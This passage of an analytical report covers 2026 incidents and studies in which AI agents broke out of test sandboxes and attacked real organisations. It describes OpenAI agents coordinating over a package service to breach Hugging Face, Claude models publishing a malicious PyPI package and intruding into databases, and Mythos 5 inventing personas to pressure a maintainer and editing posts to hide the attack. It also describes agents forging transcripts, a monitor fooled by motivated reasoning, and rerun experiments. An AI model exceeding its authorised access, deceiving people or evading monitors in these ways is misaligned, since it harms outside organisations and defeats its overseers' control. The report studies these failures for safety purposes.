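The unintended ways out answer part of the objection, because nobody had planted them. But they also relied on publicly known weaknesses, so they are no evidence that these models could discover a new one.

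AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which reduces the risk that models have seen the exact problems. OpenAI had a similar concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it might have learned about the older flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version labelled June–August 2026. That version helps separate skill from memory, though it doesn't test whether an agent can leave a sandbox.

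### What remains untested about well-configured sandboxes

The published success rates apply only to containers that have one of the benchmark's weaknesses. To estimate the risk for a particular sandbox, its owner would also need to know how likely it is to have such a weakness. Suppose an agent scores 100% at level 1, and 10% of a company's containers have a level 1 misconfiguration. If the agent always escapes from those and never from the others, it will escape from 10% of the company's containers. If the company fixed half of the faulty containers, that figure would fall to 5%.

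The public benchmark has no task in which the container is fully updated, correctly configured and free of planted weaknesses. AISI's Zero Energy exercise removed the planted route from a simulated network, and a similar test for containers would be informative. Even if a model never escaped in 90 attempts, the number each model had on SandboxEscapeBench, its true success rate could be as high as about 4%, by the statistical method used for AISI's networks. The result would also apply only to that model, token budget and sandbox.

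The benchmark also did not test whether agents could escape from a virtual machine. An agent completed its task once it read the flag inside the virtual machine. The agents' success against containers is therefore little indication of how they would do against virtual machines, which are a stronger barrier. Large cloud providers typically run customers' code in small virtual machines or with other additional isolation, while many open-source agents and developers' tools still rely on ordinary containers.

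The agents were also instructed and permitted to escape, so their results do not show how often an agent would try to escape without being told to. Outside the benchmark, OpenAI has described a model that often kept working when a sandbox blocked it, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. According to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*, OpenAI said its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a sealed test environment and then reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

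## Incident reports from 2026

The agents in SandboxEscapeBench were allowed to escape their sandboxes, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed tests in which agents had acted against real organisations or people without authorisation. Their reports are some of the best public evidence of how agents explore systems that nobody had prepared for a test. But the reports come from the organisations whose tests went wrong, and cover only what those organisations noticed.

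The main cases differ in how the agents came to have internet access.

| How the way out arose | Case | What the agents' instructions said about internet access | Time until the tester or developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Unclear, because OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt | 11 days from reaching the internet to the alert that exposed it |
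| Open route, left by accident | Three Claude models in Anthropic's tests, April or later | There was none | About three months for the earliest |
| Open route, left by accident | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | There was none | At least six months |
| Open route, left on purpose | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests, July | No rule against using it beyond the task | Up to three days |

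### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to capture a flag. Two outside groups later examined what happened: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions restricted agents to the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not include the exact prompt in its own report. Outsiders therefore can't check what OpenAI told the agents about the network.

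The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal package service that did. They got past the network controls by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. On 9 July, two agents had separately taken control of the virtual machine around their container, the step that SandboxEscapeBench measures. OpenAI says its network controls still kept one of them off the internet until it turned to the package service.

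In May, during training, agents in separate sandboxes also began using the service to communicate, which OpenAI had not intended. One agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the shared information to reach the internet.

In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents using the same service and left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents, most of them also stuck, had posted 1,188 messages. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that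 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

With the board, an agent no longer had to work everything out for itself. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them. It later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds abandoned other projects to use it. One agent with a large token budget handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent.

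Running many agents also makes a rare discovery likely. If an agent working alone has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the successful agent can leave a message, the others only have to read it, so testing single agents could badly underestimate what such a group will find.

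Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected machines) in less than 13 hours. They also used accounts and software belonging to customers of two other companies. Separately, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July.

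This incident is stronger evidence of independent exploration than the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The agents chose their own target and found their way through a large working network without human direction. However, they had far more attempts, time and tokens than an agent gets in an ordinary test, so the incident shows what the group could do but not how often a single agent would succeed.

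The same agents misjudged how their test was scored. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on their wanting to find solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and received full marks.

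#### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. After the crash in July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. The managers leading the response still did not understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

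Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials led OpenAI to investigate. The alert came 11 days after the agents returned to the internet and nearly eight weeks after their first known access in May. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

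### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

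All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic gave the agent a fictional scenario and a target machine, but did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where it could look for the flag. The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In each run, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

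Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. The company's web address matched the name of the fictional target, which the model had trouble reaching. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that it had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code. It first had to open an account there, which took many failed attempts to get a phone number and then an email address. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to get into one of the company's databases. Claude had not known the company existed,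 so it reached this system more through persistence and luck than through understanding the network.

Anthropic's internal research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the system as real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied that case in less depth than the others.

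In the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of technical skill than the attack on Hugging Face. But they show that an agent with an open connection and many hours can find some poorly protected system, even when it can't reach the one it was sent to attack.

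Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it managed to reach had detected the activity. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the malicious package after an hour, but Anthropic only learned what its model had done from the July review.

A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testers had reported models exceeding the intended boundaries of a test. OpenAI explains in the announcement, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), that Irregular had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. The name of the fictional target again matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real website.

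### AISI's deliberate connection

The other tester was AISI, which had connected its agents to the internet on purpose so that they could download tools. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. Each agent had to solve the range, for instance by reaching a protected piece of data. AISI had not told the agents to use the internet only for the task or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training needed such instructions.

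In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

The most serious activity came from Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

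One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The agents at OpenAI had communicated through an internal service instead. In both cases, an agent could learn about its surroundings from notes left by other agents as well as from its own exploration.

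This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. It acted much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic. However, it had no monitoring for watching the agents as they worked, and it might have missed an agent that used an ordinary connection. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

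### Reports from the autumn

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more ordinary incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government ones, both in tests and in the company's own use. Usually it had found a way around a restriction. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 did poorly on SandboxEscapeBench, but filling in a web form doesn't require the skills that benchmark tests.

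OpenAI had another incident in September, about two months after it cut back its research sandboxes' network access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a research model gained limited access to the internet and that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The model may have broken out or used a route that was already open, so this case does not fit clearly into any row of the table.

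### How common were these incidents?

AISI and Anthropic have both published counts, which give wildly different rates.

| Tests | What was counted | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | Runs with unsanctioned action on the internet | 10 | 122 runs | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | The same | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 1 | 35 runs | 3% |
| Anthropic, July review | Runs that gained unauthorised access to real systems | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in about 23,500 |
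| Anthropic, wider review | The same | 7 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in about 69 million |

Anthropic's rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 between its two reviews, even though Anthropic found one more run in the second. The second review was wider, covering training records, the logs of helper agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. Most of these presumably gave Claude no reason or opportunity to attack anyone, so including them lowers the rate without showing that Claude behaves any better. By contrast, AISI's 122 runs all gave a model an offensive task and an open connection.

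The two organisations also counted different things. AISI included attempts that failed, as its most serious ones did, while Anthropic included only cases in which Claude got into someone's systems. AISI's count might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

AISI and Anthropic also searched differently. AISI had few enough runs for experts to examine them alongside an automatic scan. Anthropic first filtered its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This second search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but Claude did not review any cases that the filter missed.

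AISI's figures are also a weak basis for comparing models. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol never did in their combined 44. But one agent took most of the 19 out-of-scope actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents picked up what it had left behind. The nine runs are therefore not independent, and the usual margins of error would overstate the certainty of the 21% figure.

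The Hugging Face case is even harder to express as a rate. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the attack, but most joined because of what a few others had posted. Counting each of the 700 as a separate incident would exaggerate how often agents start such an attack, but a rate based on a single incident would hide how readily they join.

METR has also collected cases from several developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 cases in which agents broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. The problem is therefore not confined to one company or model, but the list can't show how common it is without the total number of agent runs.

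### What incident reports leave out

An incident proves that an agent can do something under real conditions, which a simulation can't fully prove. But it is poor evidence of why the agent did it, because the task, the instructions, the open connection and the model were all present and could each have contributed. To separate their effects, researchers need controlled reruns in which they change one thing at a time.

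There may also be incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic looked for incidents involving its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its July search missed the earliest one. Most victims of Anthropic's incidents had not noticed them. First accounts can be wrong too. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it has since concluded that Claude's behaviour was misaligned.

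Outside investigators can correct some of this, if the company gives them enough access. At OpenAI, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. (Forlini gives the start as 7 July, and nearly all the records the investigators saw date from then or later.) The investigation did not cover the training runs in which agents had first learned to leave messages, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI had also restricted access to the research model that did most of the attacking, so the investigators could not question it or run experiments on it.

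OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from gaps marked in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some editing decisions.

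OpenAI's first selection of records was too narrow, consisting of about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, it provided a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimates that the transcripts it received cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. They provide good coverage of the agents that took part but almost no information about the natural comparison group, the many thousands of agents that had similar tasks and never joined.

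Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of the model lying but could not rule it out. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's choice of excerpts.

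Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more careful forgeries, which would have been harder to find.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic's staff may also share confidential information with METR. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check its reading of that case.

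## Reruns of the incidents: what agents misjudged

The models in Anthropic's four incidents were good at finding and getting into systems, but much worse at working out whether those systems were real and whether the task allowed them to be there. To find out what caused these mistakes, Anthropic restarted its models partway through the recorded attempts and changed what they saw. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the results for the three incidents the company had disclosed in July.

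### How a rerun works

Because an agent works from the record of its attempt so far, researchers can cut that record off just before a harmful action, give it back to the model and let it choose again. The model may choose differently each time, so they repeat this and count how often it takes the harmful action. They then change one detail in the record, such as the output of an earlier command, and count again. If the model now takes the action less often, the change is probably the reason.

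Some of Anthropic's reruns lasted one step and others several. In the longer ones, another Claude model simulated the output of each command. Anthropic also interrupted the attempts to ask the model questions, such as whether its actions might affect real systems. In a third kind of test, it showed single pieces of output to copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the record.

These methods have several weaknesses. Made-up output may look less real than the original. A restarted model also begins with a record of its own misbehaviour and may carry on, so a rerun can't show how often the model would get into that position in the first place. Other models graded the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. The wording of a question also affected the answer. Asking "What's going on?"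 often got a different reply than asking "Are you connected to the real internet?"

### Mythos 5 and the "simulated" internet

Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, reached the real internet early in its attempt but kept calling it a simulation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the attempt and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the output to be real. During the attempt, the model had clearly recognised output as real only three times, about 1% of the total. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% was real.

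This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias, mainly because the original model's prompt had wrongly ruled out internet access. An agent that trusts such a statement should be more sceptical of signs that it is online, and the fresh copies had no such reason for doubt. Nobody had asked the original model to judge each piece of output either, but this matters little, since of the pieces it did judge, it called only about 1.5% real.

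However, the prompt can't easily explain why the model's answers changed during the attempt. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to upload the package, the model said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating. It then rose to about 40% after the scaffold replaced the long record with a summary (compaction). This suggests that something in the model's accumulated work was affecting its judgement.

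Anthropic next strengthened the evidence that the target was real by adding details typical of a live service, such as genuine certificate information. It did this at two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just as it was about to commit to its plan. At the second point, the additions raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. At the earlier point it did so in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the additions again had no clear effect. In one rerun it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless" after noting that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation.

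A single explicit line had much more effect. When Anthropic added a statement to the output that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went on to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Mythos 5 could therefore act on the fact that the internet was real when told so directly, but strong hints were not enough. This is a serious weakness in an agent on an unfamiliar network, because real systems seldom display such a statement.

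### The research model's failed test

Anthropic's internal research model investigated the question much more thoroughly. It reached the internet while looking for its target machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model spent about 50,000 tokens considering and testing whether what it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

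The security certificates matched those of real providers, but a missing well-known public storage location and some implausibly fast replies suggested a simulation. Still, the model could have read the evidence more accurately. It judged 31% of the observations to be signs of a real system, 38% to be signs of a simulation and 24% to be ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A fresh copy of the model judged 66% to be signs of a real system. When Anthropic reran this part of the attempt, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

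The model had to decide whether someone had built a working copy of the internet for one exercise or had left a connection open. Leaving a connection open takes only an ordinary mistake, so a few odd replies should not have been enough to make a copy the more likely explanation.

The model later attacked systems near its old target, thinking they were other competitors' machines. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, but Anthropic found that this was probably luck. In reruns from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when Anthropic added a sentence to its reasoning saying that the situation was real.

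Even with a low chance of stopping at any one point, the model might have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10). But if the same mistaken belief carried over from one stretch to the next, the model might continue for much longer. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

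#### A way to give up

The research model had no approved way to abandon its task. Anthropic reran the incident with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty, by giving a valid reason, if a fault made it impossible. In reruns from the point where the target had shut down, the model gave up within four turns every time. In reruns from the later point where it had been considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

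This option might also have prevented the incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it running. It tried to give up seven more times.

When Anthropic showed the research model only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model recognized them and did not attack in any rerun. But each time, it then began searching for another target that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching like this may eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one, so clearer evidence was not a full substitute for a way out.

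### Opus 4.7: reachable and therefore allowed

When Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 during the attack, it said 89% of the time that it had found a real company. But 75% of the time it also said that it was authorised to use the company's system. Its usual explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, because the system was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional target.

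This inference is flawed because a machine with an open internet connection can reach almost any public website. Being able to load one is therefore hardly any evidence of permission. The matching name was better evidence, but it could also have been a coincidence. In its reasoning during reruns, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

Anthropic made two kinds of change to find out which mistake was causing the attack. One made the company look more real, and the other made it clearer that the model had no permission.

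| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which the model only read pages or data | Reruns in which it altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message in the user's turn that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

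More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already believed it was. Clues about permission had a large effect. The notice on the company's system did not stop all activity, but most of what remained was harmless reading, such as browsing public pages. In Munirathinam's earlier experiment with login notices, most models also often withdrew when they saw a notice that they were unwelcome.

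Opus 4.7 could also correct itself when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. In every case, the model conceded that the authorisation did not cover such a system, and in one reply it added that it had probably deleted a real user's record. Its mistake was therefore partly inattention, since it could reason properly about permission but hardly ever did so while working.

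The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake. It treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, though it never described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic asked, it always said the exercise gave it permission.

### How quickly a reminder fades

Anthropic also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems and accounts named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between that message and the point being rerun.

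| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

So a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, in an attempt that lasted more than 1,800 actions. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. It suspects momentum also contributed to the model's biased reading of new evidence.

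The reminder's effect may fade more slowly than these figures suggest. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original record, which had no reminder, so the model would have seen itself ignoring the instruction. In a live attempt, it might have stopped as soon as it got the reminder. The experiment also doesn't test whether a clear rule at the start would have kept the model from forming the plan.

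### Mistaken belief, biased reasoning or indifference?

In July, Anthropic largely accepted Mythos 5's explanation that it had attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. AISI was more cautious about its own incident, and in an August report that Willison quotes, it called it "uncertain" how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it means a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

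The July explanation still has some support. Anthropic had told the models something false about internet access, the original targets were simulated, and an unambiguous correction stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package. Models also do much of their training in simulations, where they are usually right to conclude that nothing is real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on mock websites by saying they were simulated. In one, it used a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Such a model might make the same assumption on the real internet.

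But an honest mistake does not explain how Mythos 5 responded to questions about its doubts. Sometimes it admitted a chance of real harm, often a small one such as 10%, and Anthropic then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 1–2% or less, without new evidence from Anthropic. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27%, against 13%).

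Biased reasoning combined with recklessness fits the evidence about Mythos 5 better than indifference alone. Indifference could explain why realism cues changed the model's words but not its actions. Anthropic found five points at which the model responded to signs that its environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. However, none of these steps was harmful in itself, and complete indifference would not easily explain the effect of the unambiguous statement.

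Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with tools that translate it into words. It looked at 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The model could have had doubts it did not express, but the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

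Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* treats the incidents as failures of alignment because the models clearly did not do what their developers intended. That judgement doesn't depend on what the models believed. Even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed there was only a 5% chance that strangers would install a malicious package, that risk should have been enough to make it stop.

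The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because accurate prompts would help an agent that is honestly mistaken but would do less for one that explains away inconvenient evidence. Biased reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews an agent's reasoning and actions after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

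### AISI's reruns

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the AISI incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. This case is a useful comparison because AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so the false statement in Anthropic's prompts can't explain the model's behaviour.

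Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, using a compaction summary of its earlier work. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some reruns, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns with simulated output, while in others it only answered questions.

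With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's output stated in more than half of reruns that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it did not attack less often, and it continued the attack in all 25 reruns with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 reruns. The statistical method used earlier for AISI's networks gives a range of about 4% to 30% for the true rate.

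These results look worse than Anthropic's, in which one clear statement stopped the original plan. Placement may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest output and AISI put its clarifications in a long summary of past work. Mythos 5 was also much further into its plan in AISI's reruns, whereas Anthropic restarted it just before it committed to one. Nobody has yet varied these two factors separately.

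Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear for just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

Such a gap doesn't prove that the model had the danger in mind when it attacked, because being asked about a danger draws attention to what the model might otherwise overlook. The models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the attempts that included an attack, depending on the model. Inattention could therefore explain some of the attacks, as it seems to have done with Opus 4.7.

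When asked directly about the maintainer, models gave poor arguments that the maintainer was part of the exercise. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers now use Claude. Mythos 5 also argued that the dates were suspicious because they were in 2026, which was the correct year. Some of its arguments were circular, such as that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because the exercise had to be solvable and other routes seemed blocked.

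Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. A strong expectation of being in a simulation could also explain why all the mistakes favored that conclusion, so the pattern doesn't prove a motive. But lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did.

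### Newer models in the same positions

Anthropic also reran the incidents from the old records with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The figures below are the approximate shares of reruns in which a model held back.

| Where the rerun started | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 is about to commit to uploading the package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
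| The research model is about to attack nearby systems | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 has just found the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| The research model has recognised a real company (up to ten actions) | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than the original model at all four points, but Opus 5 did better at only two. Even Mythos 5.1 usually failed to stand down within ten actions at the last point, where the record contained a long series of attacks. Because these models were continuing from another model's decisions, Anthropic also tested them from the start of new simulated exercises.

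In one set of runs, the only way to solve the challenge was to go outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. Those two took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

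A second set covered ordinary software work that the agent could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%, so this tendency does not simply increase with a model's capability. In a simplified copy of OpenAI's incident, none of the production models attacked Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tests did so in 38% of runs.

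Training may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic left some early exercises out of Mythos 5's training, which it now calls a mistake. These exercises rewarded a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Another version trained with more such exercises had a median score for biased reasoning of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic still has not found a single root cause.

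### GPT-6 Astra in simulated exercises

AISI has run similar tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attack activity than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker targets software that other people use, as a way into their systems. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and other language models simulated everything outside the agent.

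In October, Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models on 100 such scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a security challenge and named the target that was in scope. The researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason it gave when it held back |
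|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
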